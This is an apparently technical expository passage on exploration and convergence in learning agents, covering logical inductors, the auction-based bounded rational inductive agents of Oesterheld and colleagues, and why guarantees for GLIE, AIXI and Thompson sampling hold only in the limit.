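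| Trader | Shares sold | Dollars collected | Unsettled shares | Lowest possible net worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells on every member | 1,024 | 7.51 | 512 | −504.49 |
| Sells only after the last result arrives | 11 | 2.00 | 1 | +1.00 |

The trader that sells on every member collects more and more money, but its possible debt grows much faster and has no limit. The cautious trader sells on members 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It never risks more than a dollar, but it collects only 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never exceeds 2 dollars. Allowing it a hundred unsettled shares instead of one would raise this limit a hundredfold but not remove it. So neither trader exploits the market.

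Late results do much less harm when the exploration rate is fixed. If the price stayed at 0.01 or above, the cautious trader would collect at least 1 cent per sale, so its income would grow without limit however far apart its sales were. Many proofs about logical inductors depend on traders being able to wait in this way for the next opportunity. When exploration fades, each opportunity is worth less than the one before, so a trader that waits between sales can end up with only a finite total income.

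### Rounds with good feedback

The mixture schedule can close this gap if the set B of rounds on which the cautious trader sells is efficiently computable. B is then in the agent's list with some positive weight p(B), so the threshold on the k-th member of B is at least p(B)/k, even if that round is only the 2ᵏ⁻¹-th member of X. If the agent stopped exploring on B, the cautious trader would eventually collect at least p(B)/k on the k-th sale. Its total income would be infinite, with only one unsettled share at a time.

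No trader can exploit a logical inductor in this way, so the agent explores infinitely often on B, and therefore also on X, which contains B. Keeping separate counts thus solves the problem of late results as well as the problem of a trader betting on powers of two.

The argument needs a set B on which each result arrives before the next member. Garrabrant and colleagues describe such sets with *deferral functions*. A function f on the positive whole numbers is a deferral function if it meets two conditions:

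1. f(n) is larger than n for every n.
2. A program can compute f(n) in a time polynomial in f(n).

The time limit depends on f(n), not on n, so a deferral function can grow very fast. The limit also ensures that a trader can tell in time whether the current round is a chosen one. On round 1,000, for example, the trader runs the program that computes f for the time allowed for an output of 1,000. If the program hasn't finished by then, its output can't be 1,000.

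A set has good feedback if its members are f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on for some increasing deferral function f, and a program can compute the result for round f(n) in time proportional to f(n + 1). The deductive process may need longer, depending on how fast it runs, but one can always space the rounds further apart.

We can construct B directly if the agent and the deductive process are both programs and the process eventually settles all the agent's choices. The first member of B can be any member of X. To find the next, we run the agent and the deductive process until the process settles whether the agent explored on the current member's round, and we count the steps. The next member of B is the first member of X after that many days. This computation takes time polynomial in the new round's number, so the construction gives a deferral function.

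Such sets can be extremely sparse. If X contains every round and settling round n takes 2ⁿ steps, a set that starts at 2 continues with roughly 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with 19,729 digits. The proof still holds because it requires only that B is infinite.

### Unbiased prices on average

Good feedback also gives a stronger guarantee about prices in general. For exploration by price, the general theorem without feedback guarantees only that the average difference between price and truth comes close to zero infinitely often. With good feedback, the average difference converges to zero. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this in a theorem called *unbiasedness from feedback*, which covers every divergent weighting that is generable from the prices and counts only rounds with good feedback.

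The proof constructs a trader that stakes a small fraction of its wealth each time. Suppose that 60% of the sentences are true but the price of each stays at 50 cents. On each round, the trader buys 0.03 shares for every dollar it has, so a true sentence raises its wealth by 1.5% and a false one lowers it by 1.5%. If it starts with 1 dollar, it has about 18 dollars after 1,000 rounds with 600 true sentences, and about 320 dollars after 2,000 rounds with 1,200. It can never lose more than its original dollar.

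The trader sells its shares on the next round of the set. By then an efficient program can determine whether the sentence is true, and a logical inductor learns to price such a sentence close to 0 or 1. If the average difference did not go to zero, the trader's wealth would grow without limit, which the logical induction criterion rules out.

This theorem alone doesn't prove that fading exploration continues forever. If the price on the k-th round is 1/k and the agent never explores, the average price over the first 1,000 rounds is about 0.0075 and the average truth value is 0. The difference goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, as the theorem requires. The trader that sells shares gives a stronger result because it adds up its income over all rounds instead of averaging it.

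### Whether the estimates become accurate

Suppose the ten keeps looking bad on B, meaning that the price of "U > 1/2", conditional on taking the ten, stays below 0.8 on every late member of B. If the agent takes the ten infinitely often on B, a trader can profit by buying one conditional contract on "U > 1/2" on each of these late rounds.

The contract earns the trader at least 0.2 if the agent takes the ten, and is void if the agent takes the five. The trader risks at most 0.8 until the result arrives. If the conditional price stayed below 0.8 on every late round of B, the trader would therefore exploit the market, so the price must rise to 0.8 or more infinitely often on B. No trader, however much money it starts with, can therefore hold the price below 0.8 on every late round of such a set.

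This does not prove that the estimate converges to the right value, because the conditional price might be low on most members of B and high on only a few. A trader could try to buy only when the price is low, but the rounds on which it buys would then depend on prices, and the mixture doesn't guarantee that the agent explores on those rounds.

Another route would be to show that the prices become accurate quickly enough. As exploration fades, the agent divides by smaller prices, which magnifies pricing errors. Suppose the agent explores with probability 1/n and the error in the prices is 1/√n. On round 10,000, dividing an error of 0.01 by 0.0001 gives 100, so the conditional price could be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the error were 1/n² instead, the result would be 0.0001, and the estimate would be very good.

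The known theorems about logical inductors do not determine which of these cases applies. When Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a price comes within some margin of the right value "in a timely manner", they do not bound how many days this takes. They also leave open how the speed of convergence depends on the inductor's computing time. For density-zero exploration, there is therefore a proof that the agent keeps trying each action on suitable sets of rounds, but proving that its estimates converge would require more than these theorems.

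At Garrabrant's talk *What would I do*, an audience member asked how fast agents that predict themselves converge. Garrabrant guessed that a more complex decision rule takes longer because the inductor needs more time to form good beliefs about it.

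## Testing promised rewards instead of exploring at random

In a logical inductor, a rich trader can make an action look bad without losing money, because bets about an action are void whenever the agent doesn't take it. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines a kind of agent that doesn't rely on such bets. It consults a collection of hypotheses, programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. The agent tests a hypothesis by following its recommendation and comparing the reward with the promise.

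### Estimates, promises and records

In each round, the agent chooses from a set of options and gives an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the reward it will receive. It then observes only the reward for the option it chose. The theory does not assume that there is a fact about what reward the other options would have given.

The agent *rejects* a hypothesis on a given round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent estimates. A *test set* for a hypothesis is a set of rounds on which the agent chose what the hypothesis recommended. The hypothesis's record on that set is

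sum over the test rounds so far of (reward − promise)

If a hypothesis promises 0.9 each time and the rewards on three tests are 0.5, 1 and 0.6, its record is −0.4 + 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.6.

Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a bounded rational inductive agent, or BRIA, if it meets two requirements:

1. No overestimation: the average of (estimate − reward) over all rounds so far is at most zero in the limit.
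2. Coverage: for every hypothesis in the collection, either the agent rejects it only finitely often, or its record on some test set goes to minus infinity over the rounds on which the agent rejects it.

Without the first requirement, the agent could always estimate 1, so no hypothesis would ever promise more. Without the second, it could always estimate 0 and ignore every hypothesis.

The agent must still explore infinitely often, but it now tests hypotheses instead of actions. A single test lowers a hypothesis's record by at most 1, so the record can fall to minus infinity only through infinitely many tests. The agent needs to run these tests only on hypotheses whose promised rewards keep exceeding what it expects to get.

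In the choice between the two banknotes, one hypothesis recommends the ten on every round and promises a reward of 1. Taking the ten always gives that reward, so the hypothesis's record is 0 on every test set, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. The agent's estimate is therefore 1 from some round on. Because the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must go to 1, so it takes the ten on all but a vanishing share of rounds.

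### An auction between hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by giving each hypothesis an amount of virtual money and holding an auction on every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises or all the money it has, whichever is less.
2. The agent follows the recommendation of the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward that the agent obtained.
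4. Every hypothesis receives an allowance. In the paper's example, the i-th hypothesis in the list gets 1/(n · i²) dollars on round n.

Suppose the first hypothesis recommends the five and the second recommends the ten, and both promise a reward of 1. The five is worth only 0.5, so the first hypothesis's promise is false. Let the first hypothesis start with 1 dollar and the second with nothing, to give the false promise an advantage.

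| Round | Bid for the five | Bid for the ten | Note taken | First hypothesis's money afterwards | Second hypothesis's money afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Five | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | Five | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.38 | Five | 1.33 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.46 | Five | 1.08 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.52 | Five | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.57 | Five | 0.67 | 0.61 |
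| 7 | 0.67 | 0.61 | Five | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.65 | Ten | 0.77 | 1.03 |
| 9 | 0.77 | 1.00 | Ten | 0.88 | 1.06 |

On round 3, for example, the first hypothesis pays 1 and receives a reward of 0.5 and an allowance of 0.33, so its money falls from 1.50 to 1.33. On round 8, the second hypothesis wins for the first time. It pays 0.65, receives 1, and can afford its full bid from then on. On round 12, the first hypothesis can bid 1 again, so the two tie. The designer may break ties either way. If ties go to the second hypothesis, the agent takes the ten forever.

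Starting the first hypothesis with 100 dollars would only delay this. Even if it won every tie, it would lose 0.5 per round and run out of money after a little over 200 rounds. The first hypothesis can only outbid the one that recommends the ten, and whenever it does, the agent checks its promise. It can't make the ten look worse, as the dominant trader in the logical inductor can.

The accounting also shows why the auction meets both requirements. No hypothesis can bid more than it has, so none goes into debt. If all start with nothing, their total money equals the allowances plus all rewards minus all winning bids, and this total can't be negative. The winning bids are the agent's estimates, so its total overestimation is at most the total allowance. Under the rule above, the allowances total about 23.7 dollars over a million rounds, so the average overestimation is at most 0.000024.

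To show coverage, consider a hypothesis that, on infinitely many rounds, promises more than the agent estimates. On each of these rounds it must have less money than it promised, since otherwise it would have bid more. But its allowances add up to infinity, so it must have lost an unlimited amount on tests, which means its record goes to minus infinity.

### How sparse the tests can be

Each hypothesis must receive an infinite total allowance, and the average allowance paid per round must go to zero. An allowance of 1/n per round satisfies both conditions, as does 1/(n · ln n), so the divergent-sum test from reinforcement learning applies too. However, the sum is now an amount of money, and the number of tests it pays for depends on how badly the hypothesis does.

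In the banknote example, the tests can stop because no hypothesis can promise more than 1. Suppose instead that the five is worth 0.4 and the ten 0.8, and that the first hypothesis still promises 1 for the five. It wins whenever it has more than 0.8 dollars, and each win leaves it with about 0.4. It then has to save until the round number has grown by about half before it can win another test. In a million rounds, the agent tests this hypothesis about 35 times and loses about 14 in reward. A hypothesis that lost only 0.01 per test could win about 1,400 tests with the same allowance.

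Hypotheses can also save money for the rounds on which they bid. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Oesterheld gives the example of a hypothesis that bids only once every 10,000 steps. Saving helps on sparse sets of rounds such as the powers of two, where an agent that explores with probability 1/n almost never explores. If the first hypothesis in the list bids only on these rounds, it collects about 0.69 dollars between consecutive bids, so it can afford to lose 0.4 dollars on each one.

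### Why the tests need no randomness

The auction is deterministic, so a program that knew all the bids could predict every test. Such predictability would ruin exploration by a logical-inductor agent, but it does no harm here because each hypothesis's promised reward is for the particular round in which the agent tests it.

Oesterheld and colleagues show why the promises are necessary by considering a simpler rule of following whichever policy has earned the highest average reward. Suppose an agent picks a number and receives it as its reward. On odd rounds it can choose 0.2 or 0.4, and on even rounds 0.6 or 0.9. One policy always takes the larger number, and the other always takes the smallest number above one half, if there is one. If the agent tests the first policy only on odd rounds and the second only on even rounds, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the second policy looks better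 even though it is worse.

Promised rewards remove this bias, as random testing would. A hypothesis that recommends the larger number can promise 0.4 on odd rounds and 0.9 on even ones. Following its recommendation always yields the promised reward, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, whichever rounds the agent uses for testing.

### Guaranteed rewards and predictors

Theorem 3 generalises the argument about the ten. Suppose that some option gives a reward of at least L whenever the agent takes it, and that an efficient program can identify the option and compute L. The value of L may change from round to round. Then, in the limit, the agent's average reward is at least the average of L.

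The words "whenever the agent takes it" matter if the environment can predict the agent. Oesterheld and colleagues give a version of Newcomb's problem in which p is the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 0.25 + 0.5p, and option 2 pays 0.25p more. An agent that always takes option 1 gets 0.75 per round, while one that always takes option 2 gets 0.25.

In the bandit literature, regret compares the agent's reward with the reward another option would have given on the same round, holding the prediction fixed. By this measure, always taking option 1 has a regret of 0.25 per round, and always taking option 2 has none. An agent that minimises regret therefore ends up with a third of the reward it would get by always taking option 1. A BRIA that doesn't randomise gets at least 0.75 on average, because a hypothesis can recommend option 1 and promise 0.75, and the agent always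 receives that reward when it follows the recommendation.

Reinforcement learners that choose by action-value estimates can't settle on option 1. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues showed in 2021 that such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning every action the learner chooses is optimal given that it follows that policy. Always taking option 1 is not ratifiable, because when p is 1, option 2 would give a reward of 1 instead of 0.75.

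It helps that the tests are predictable, because unforeseen exploration would mislead the agent, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A predictor that can run the auction can predict when the agent will test option 2, so the agent receives a reward of only 0.25 for the test.

### Random and pseudorandom lotteries

A BRIA also learns to value lotteries at their average payoff. Suppose one option pays 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, while another always pays 0.5, and a hypothesis recommends the lottery and promises 0.59. After 10,000 tests, the hypothesis's record is about +100, with a standard deviation of about 49, and it keeps rising. The agent can therefore reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The same argument works for any promise below 0.6, so the agent's average reward must be at least 0.6 in the limit.

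Theorem 4 extends this to payoffs that are fixed by mathematics but hard to compute. For instance, an agent might choose on round t between a known amount and a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. If the digits are unpredictable for the agent, it learns to take the bet when the known amount is below 0.5 and to refuse it when the known amount is above 0.5, except on a vanishing share of rounds.

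The theorem requires the payoffs to be pseudorandom relative to the agent's computing power, because the agent determines when to test. If the auction could identify the rounds where the digit is 0, it might test an honest hypothesis only on those rounds and reject it unfairly. A BRIA needs pseudorandomness only from the lottery, not from its own tests.

### Two agents in the same game

Theorem 5 concerns two BRIAs that play the same game with each other every round. It is a folk theorem, the game-theory term for a result that a wide range of outcomes can be stable. The range depends on each player's *maximin* value, the most that the player can guarantee with a single action whatever the other does. If a pattern of play gives both players more than their maximin values, some pair of BRIAs can approximate it as closely as desired. Conversely, each BRIA's average reward is at least its maximin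 value in the limit.

In one Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 1, and the other gets 0. Mutual cooperation gives each player more than the maximin value of 0.3, so two BRIAs can learn to cooperate almost always. In the folk theorems for repeated games, players cooperate now to avoid punishment later, but a BRIA aims only for reward on the current round.

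The proof constructs a pair of agents. Both might, for example, estimate a reward of 0.6 on every round and cooperate on 96% of rounds. They jointly select the remaining rounds at random or pseudorandomly. On those rounds, one agent tests hypotheses that promise more than 0.6 while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 0.9 gets only 0.3 on these tests, so its record falls without limit and the agents may keep rejecting it.

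The same tests would discredit an honest hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 0.7, because cooperating earns 0 whenever the other agent defects. The criterion lets the agents test a hypothesis under conditions that differ from ordinary rounds, so they can meet it and still reject hypotheses unfairly. The theorem therefore also permits much worse patterns, such as one player averaging 0.85 and the other 0.35, or both averaging just over 0.3.

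In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld says he has "very mixed feelings" about folk theorems for a related setting, in which players submit programs that can read each other's code. Many of the outcomes these theorems allow are very bad for a player, and having more possible outcomes makes it harder for the players to coordinate on a good one.

It is also unclear whether two agents that each run an ordinary auction would learn to cooperate. An agent playing an exact copy of itself does, since both always make the same choice. But if hypotheses in one agent's auction can defect on rounds unrelated to what happens in the other's, cooperation can break down. In Oesterheld's experiments, described on AXRP, the agents generally learned to defect, although the hypotheses were simple and not designed to coordinate across the two auctions.

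### What the tests still cost

A logical inductor can test a new trader by giving it a tiny amount of money, which barely moves the prices. An agent can't test advice about decisions in a similarly safe way. As Oesterheld explains in the 2023 interview, one can check whether a person's predictions come true without acting on them, but one has to follow advice to exercise more to learn whether it was good. An agent that must sometimes act on untested hypotheses will therefore occasionally follow a disastrous one.

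For the same reason, a BRIA's choices converge only in frequency. If it has to name a fair price for a bet on a coin toss, it will name 0.5 on almost all rounds, but it will also name every other available price infinitely often. A logical inductor's prices for a comparable sequence of sentences converge to 0.5 without such interruptions.

The auction is much easier to compute than a logical inductor, because it only has to find the highest bid, while a logical inductor has to find prices at which all trades balance. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a BRIA needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses it covers, by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. They also prove that some extra time is unavoidable if the agent often has a real choice and estimates less than 1. If the agent were as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different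 option and promise 1. The agent could never test that hypothesis, because it would never follow its recommendation.

The theory is limited to agents that care only about the current round's reward. Oesterheld suggests extending it by having hypotheses promise discounted future rewards, but has not analysed this in detail. Under this extension, a hypothesis with a good 100-step plan would have to lower its bid because another hypothesis might outbid it halfway through and ruin the plan.

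The theorems also don't establish how soon the agent will do well. According to Oesterheld, the speed depends on how long it takes before a good hypothesis is first tested and on how much else the agent tests. Under the allowance of 1/(n · i²), the third hypothesis in the list can bid more than 0.5 after 51 rounds, the fifth after about 150,000 and the tenth after about 3 × 10²¹. Multiplying all allowances by 100 would let the tenth hypothesis bid that much after a single round. It would also raise the limit on total overestimation over a million rounds from about 24 to about 2,400, because every bad hypothesis would have 100 times as much money to spend.

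## Why the guarantees hold only in the limit

The GLIE theorem, the logical induction criterion and the requirements for a BRIA all guarantee good behaviour eventually, but none gives a bound on how long that takes. This has several separate causes, and a designer can remove some of them by assuming more about the agent or its environment.

### Replacing the first billion rounds

Suppose an agent presses B on each of the first billion rounds and then follows any GLIE policy for the two buttons. Its overall policy is also GLIE, because it still presses both buttons infinitely often and becomes greedy in the limit. The step sizes still meet their conditions, because dropping finitely many terms from a divergent sum leaves it divergent. The convergence theorem for SARSA therefore applies, although the agent loses about 300 million in reward before it first tries A.

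For any deadline, some GLIE policy doesn't try A until the deadline has passed, so the GLIE conditions alone can't imply a deadline.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a matching result for prices. If two price sequences differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. A logical inductor would therefore remain one even if someone set every price to 0 on day 23. Traders could profit from that day's prices, but only by a finite amount, and exploiting the market requires unlimited gains.

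This argument no longer applies once the designer chooses a specific schedule, such as ε = 0.1/n from the first round. A theorem about that schedule could include a deadline, unless the environment prevents it.

### Two problems with the same evidence

Suppose button B always gives 0.5, as before, and button A gives 1 with probability 0.2 in one problem and 0.8 in the other. The agent knows what B gives and starts with an estimate of 0 for A. On round n it explores with probability ε = 0.1/n, choosing uniformly between the buttons when it does. Until it first tries A, it therefore presses A on round n with probability 0.05/n.

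Until that first press, the agent sees exactly the same rewards in both problems. The chance that it has not pressed A by round N is

(1 − 0.05) · (1 − 0.05/2) · … · (1 − 0.05/N)

which is about 0.49 after a million rounds and 0.24 after a trillion. Now suppose that the two problems are equally likely and that someone guesses from the agent's record which one it faces. If the agent has pressed A with probability q, the guess is correct with probability at most q + (1 − q)/2. After a million rounds this is 76%, however clever the guesser.

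More exploration helps here because one press of A is already informative. It helps much less if A's average reward is 0.49 in one problem and 0.51 in the other. By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, a guess based on k presses of A is correct with probability at most about

1/2 + δ · √k/2

where δ is the difference between the two averages. With δ = 0.02, fourteen presses allow at most 54% accuracy. For any number of presses, a small enough δ keeps the accuracy close to 50%, so no number of presses is enough to find the better button in every bandit.

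However, an agent that picks the wrong button in this example loses only 0.01 per round. This is why optimistic methods can have a single worst-case regret bound of order √N for all gaps. The similarity between two problems therefore rules out a deadline for finding the best action, but not one for getting the average loss below a given level.

No bound on the loss is possible when a large reward can stay hidden from any given amount of exploration. The row of states from earlier is an example if the designer doesn't know its length. In N steps, an agent can move at most N states to the right. If the row is longer than that, the agent's experience is the same whether or not there is a reward at the end.

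### What "in a timely manner" means

Many theorems about logical inductors conclude that the prices become accurate "in a timely manner". For a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … with correct probabilities p₁, p₂, …, Garrabrant and colleagues define this as follows:

for every ε > 0 there is a day N such that |Pₙ(φₙ) − pₙ| < ε for all n > N

The prices are timely in that they can be right long before the proofs appear, but they have to be right only after some day N. Garrabrant and colleagues note that their definition sets no limit on how large N can be. An inductor that starts getting these prices right on day 10¹⁰⁰ satisfies the definition.

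"Logical Induction" discusses convergence rates only briefly, because its definitions are designed for theoretical clarity, not efficiency. The running time of its algorithm depends on the order in which it lists traders and tries out fractional prices, and the paper doesn't specify that order. The paper describes a likely trade-off between how long an inductor computes each day and how many days its prices take to settle, but leaves measuring it as an open problem.

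They do prove one limit that applies to every logical inductor over a theory strong enough to describe computer programs. No program can take a provable sentence and a margin and compute a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1. Suppose there were such a program. Then we could find out whether any given sentence φ is provable by running two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of φ.
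2. Look for a margin and a day, later than the program's deadline for that margin, on which the price of φ is still too low.

If φ is provable, the first search succeeds and the second can't. If φ is not provable, the second search succeeds, because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence converges to a value below 1. Running both searches would therefore decide whether φ is provable. No program can do this for every sentence in such a theory, so the deadlines can't be computable.

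This proof concerns all sentences together. It doesn't rule out a deadline for sentences about an agent's choices, because the deductive process eventually settles each of them. For these sentences, the difficulty is how much money the traders have.

### How long money can keep a price wrong

In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, the k-th trader, held to a budget of b dollars, trades at a fraction 2^(−k−b) of full size. Without a dominant trader, the earlier limit caps its scaled-down gains at 3 dollars. For k = 100 and b = 1, its full-size gains could therefore reach 3 · 2¹⁰¹, or about 7.6 × 10³⁰ dollars. If the trader gains 20 cents from each pricing error, the proof allows about 4 × 10³¹ errors. Another trader may correct the prices much sooner, but the criterion doesn't require this.

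A dominant trader can also delay the correction. In the earlier example, where the other side's money tripled on every exploration round, the dominant trader lost 3ᵐ − 1 dollars over the first m of those rounds. Five million dollars would cover 14 exploration rounds, about as many as an agent that explores with probability 1/n has in its first million rounds. With 23 trillion dollars, the trader could cover 28 exploration rounds and last for about a trillion rounds in total. The criterion allows the trader any finite amount of money, so for any number of rounds, some logical inductor keeps undervaluing the ten for that long.

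In both cases, the traders' money limits the number of errors but not when the last one happens. Similarly, a price can swing between 40 and 60 cents only finitely often, but the last swing may come after a billion days without one.

A close parallel in probability theory is the running score of a fair game, which the proof of the extended Borel-Cantelli lemma also uses. If the score always stays between 0 and 1, it rises from below 0.4 to above 0.6 at most twice on average, even over infinitely many rounds. But *On quantitative convergence for stochastic processes* (2024) points out that closely related processes, whose expected change is never negative or never positive, generally have no computable rate of convergence. Getting a rate requires further assumptions about what one can compute.

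### Assumptions that make a deadline possible

The finite-time bound for Q-learning with fading exploration is possible because its assumptions exclude the examples above. Singh, Chandak and colleagues fix how fast exploration fades from the first step on, so the agent can't waste a billion rounds first. They also assume finitely many states and bounded rewards. Finally, they require a state that the agent reaches from anywhere within an expected time of at most a constant divided by the frequency of the rarest state-action pair. This time may grow as exploration fades, but only at a known rate. The bound depends on the size of the table, the constants and the rates, so a designer who doesn't know them can't use it to calculate when the estimates will be accurate enough.

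Limiting the environments the agent might be in can also give a finite bound. If there are N candidate environments, all deterministic, the agent can assume the most favourable one that fits its observations and follow the best policy for it. Either the agent does as well as it expected, or it sees something that rules the candidate out, which can happen at most N − 1 times. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) bounds the number of steps on which such an agent does much worse than the best policy.

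When rewards are random, a single observation may not rule out any candidate environment. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, still give an algorithm that, with high probability, is nearly optimal on all but about N · (log N)² steps, where N is the number of candidates. Leaving out constants, this is about 48,000 steps for a thousand candidates and 190 million for a million. For infinite classes, they show that a bound covering all environments at once depends on whether the class is compact. Roughly, a class is compact if, for any margin of error, finitely many environments can be chosen so that every member of the class is within that margin of at least one of them.

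A logical inductor can't rely on a limited class, because it has to withstand every polynomial-time trader. For every day T, some of these traders do nothing until T and then begin to bet on a new pattern. On any given day, infinitely many traders have yet to make their first trade, so no finite selection can represent the rest. The inductor also has to work with any deductive process, however slowly it settles sentences.

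### Environments that remember everything

In environments that are not Markov decision processes, what happens next may depend on everything the agent has done and seen. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demo of agents for such environments, explains that one can in general compare an agent with the best policy only in the limit, because the time the agent needs to learn depends on the environment.

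*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this standard, using discounted values between 0 and 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment in the class, the difference between the optimal value and the agent's value goes to zero. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of this difference over all steps so far goes to zero. The weak version allows infinitely many serious mistakes if the fraction of steps they occupy goes to zero.

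They prove that no agent without randomness can meet the strong version in all deterministic computable environments. Suppose that "up" always pays 0.5, "down" pays nothing, and γ is 0.9. Three "downs" in a row reduce the agent's value at the start of the run from 0.5 to at most 0.3645, so there must be a step T after which a strongly optimal agent never makes such a run.

A second environment is identical to the first until T. From then on, the third "down" in a row pays 1, and so does every later "down". The agent never discovers this, because it behaves exactly as in the first environment. Its value is at most 0.5, while always going down is worth 0.81.

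No deterministic program can meet even the weak version, because an environment can run the same program and give a reward of 1 only for the action the agent doesn't take. If the agent is far-sighted enough, it fails even if it is too powerful for any computer to run. Lattimore and Hutter use a discount function that puts half the remaining weight at step t beyond step 2t. At step one million, half the weight is therefore on rewards more than a million steps away, and an environment could place a reward after a million "downs". Checking repeatedly for such rewards would take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

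### Why exploration has to last a whole planning horizon

With ordinary discounting, a weakly optimal policy exists, but no program can compute it. The agent follows the best policy for the first environment in its list that fits everything it has seen. On step n, it also starts a burst of random actions with probability 1/n, and the burst lasts about log n steps. In a million steps, it spends only about 100 on these bursts.

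Isolated exploratory steps wouldn't be enough, because an agent that went back up after each one would never get the reward for three "downs" in a row. The environment could require a longer run, but a fixed discount factor limits how long a run can matter. With γ = 0.9, rewards more than 22 steps ahead carry less than a tenth of the total weight. So if some policy is much better than the agent's own, the difference must appear within a limited number of steps, called the effective horizon. The exploratory bursts keep getting longer, so they eventually cover any fixed horizon.

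In the proof, the agent's choice of environment changes only finitely often, because the true environment is in the list and always fits the observations. If the final choice led to a policy that was much worse on average, infinitely many bursts would start at moments when the better policy would reveal the error. Each of these bursts has some fixed positive probability of following the better policy, so with probability one at least one does, and the agent would have to drop its supposedly final choice.

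The wait for a particular sequence of exploratory actions may be extremely long. With two actions to choose from, about one random burst in 4.2 million matches a given sequence of 22 actions. The expected number of bursts by step N is about ln N, so for it to reach 4.2 million, N must be a number with about 1.8 million digits.

### Thompson sampling and recoverable mistakes

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, study an agent that explores without random bursts. The agent assigns a probability to every environment in a list and updates these probabilities as it learns. It draws an environment according to these probabilities, follows that environment's best policy for one effective horizon, and draws again.

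The expected difference between the optimal value and this agent's value goes to zero. The agent keeps drawing every environment whose probability doesn't vanish, including the true one, so it keeps testing those environments' best policies. Eventually, the drawn environment is likely to match the true one on what would happen under either one's best policy. If the value of each of these two policies differs by at most x between the environments, following the drawn environment's best policy loses at most 2x.

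Committing to a plan for a whole horizon can also lower the agent's value. In one of their examples, a two-step detour is currently worthless but might become valuable at any time, so the agent has to keep trying it. If the detour never becomes valuable, the agent would do better to turn back after the first step, but it completes the plan. With γ = 0.9, its value therefore falls at least 0.045 below the optimum infinitely often, so it isn't strongly optimal.

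Leike and colleagues left open whether any agent that randomises could be strongly asymptotically optimal. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) showed that one can be, in all computable environments, if its horizon is bounded. Their agent is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in.

These results concern the value from the agent's current position onwards and ignore reward lost to earlier mistakes. An agent caught in an inescapable trap counts as asymptotically optimal, because all its actions there are equally good. To bound regret, Leike and colleagues therefore assume that mistakes are *recoverable*. They compare an agent that has followed the best policy from the start with one that has followed the worst policy for t − 1 steps and then switches to the best. The difference between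 their expected values from step t on must go to zero as t grows.

Whether an environment meets this condition depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a mistake takes 100 steps to undo. With a fixed γ of 0.9, those 100 steps carry almost all of the agent's remaining weight, however late the mistake happens. Leike and colleagues also consider a discount function under which the horizon grows roughly as √t. If the mistake happens at step one million, the 100 steps then carry only about 5% of the weight, and the share is smaller still for later mistakes.

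If mistakes are recoverable and the horizon grows more slowly than t, any agent whose expected shortfall in value goes to zero has sublinear regret. The proof picks a small margin x and a step t₀ after which the expected shortfall stays small enough. After m steps, regret is then at most about

t₀ + x · m + (a constant) · (the horizon at step m)

After dividing by m, the first and last terms vanish as m grows, leaving x, which can be arbitrarily small. But the theorem gives no bound on t₀. If t₀ is a trillion, the bound is uninformative for the first trillion steps. Recoverability therefore turns a limit on future value into a limit on average regret, but still gives no time by which average regret must be small. Leike and colleagues think concrete rates are probably impossible for such a large class of environments.

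### Exploration steps or planned experiments

An agent might also explore only when it expects to benefit. *Musings on Exploration* argues for this and against separate exploration steps. It uses the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI gives every computable environment some probability, with more for simpler ones, and follows the plan with the highest expected reward. It experiments if it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by experimenting. By AIXI's own probabilities, adding exploration steps would make its plan worse, so the post predicts that an agent able to rewrite its own code would remove them.

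However, planned experiments don't provide the limit guarantees. Lattimore and Hutter cite Laurent Orseau's proof that no agent of this kind with a fixed prior is even weakly optimal in all computable environments, because AIXI eventually stops exploring in some of them.

An example from Leike and colleagues compares Thompson sampling with a planner that maximizes expected discounted reward. One option always gives a reward of 0.95. Of 100 others, one gives 1 and the rest give 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. With γ = 0.9, the planner takes the safe option forever, which loses 5 in the first 100 rounds compared with always choosing the best option. Thompson sampling tries about half of the other options before it finds the best one, losing about 50. The planner's loss reaches 50 after 1,000 rounds and continues to grow, so only Thompson sampling becomes optimal in the limit.

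The post concedes that a bad prior can also trap a planner. If AIXI starts out nearly certain that any departure from one fixed sequence of actions leads to disaster, it never departs and never learns otherwise, much like an agent facing a dominant trader. The post proposes letting the agent ask a human early on whenever it suspects that an action is irreversible. Later, according to the post, the agent will find evidence elsewhere. For example, small nuclear tests show what a large arsenal would do. A commenter replies that such evidence may not exist, because a simple hypothesis can predict everything correctly until one critical decision.

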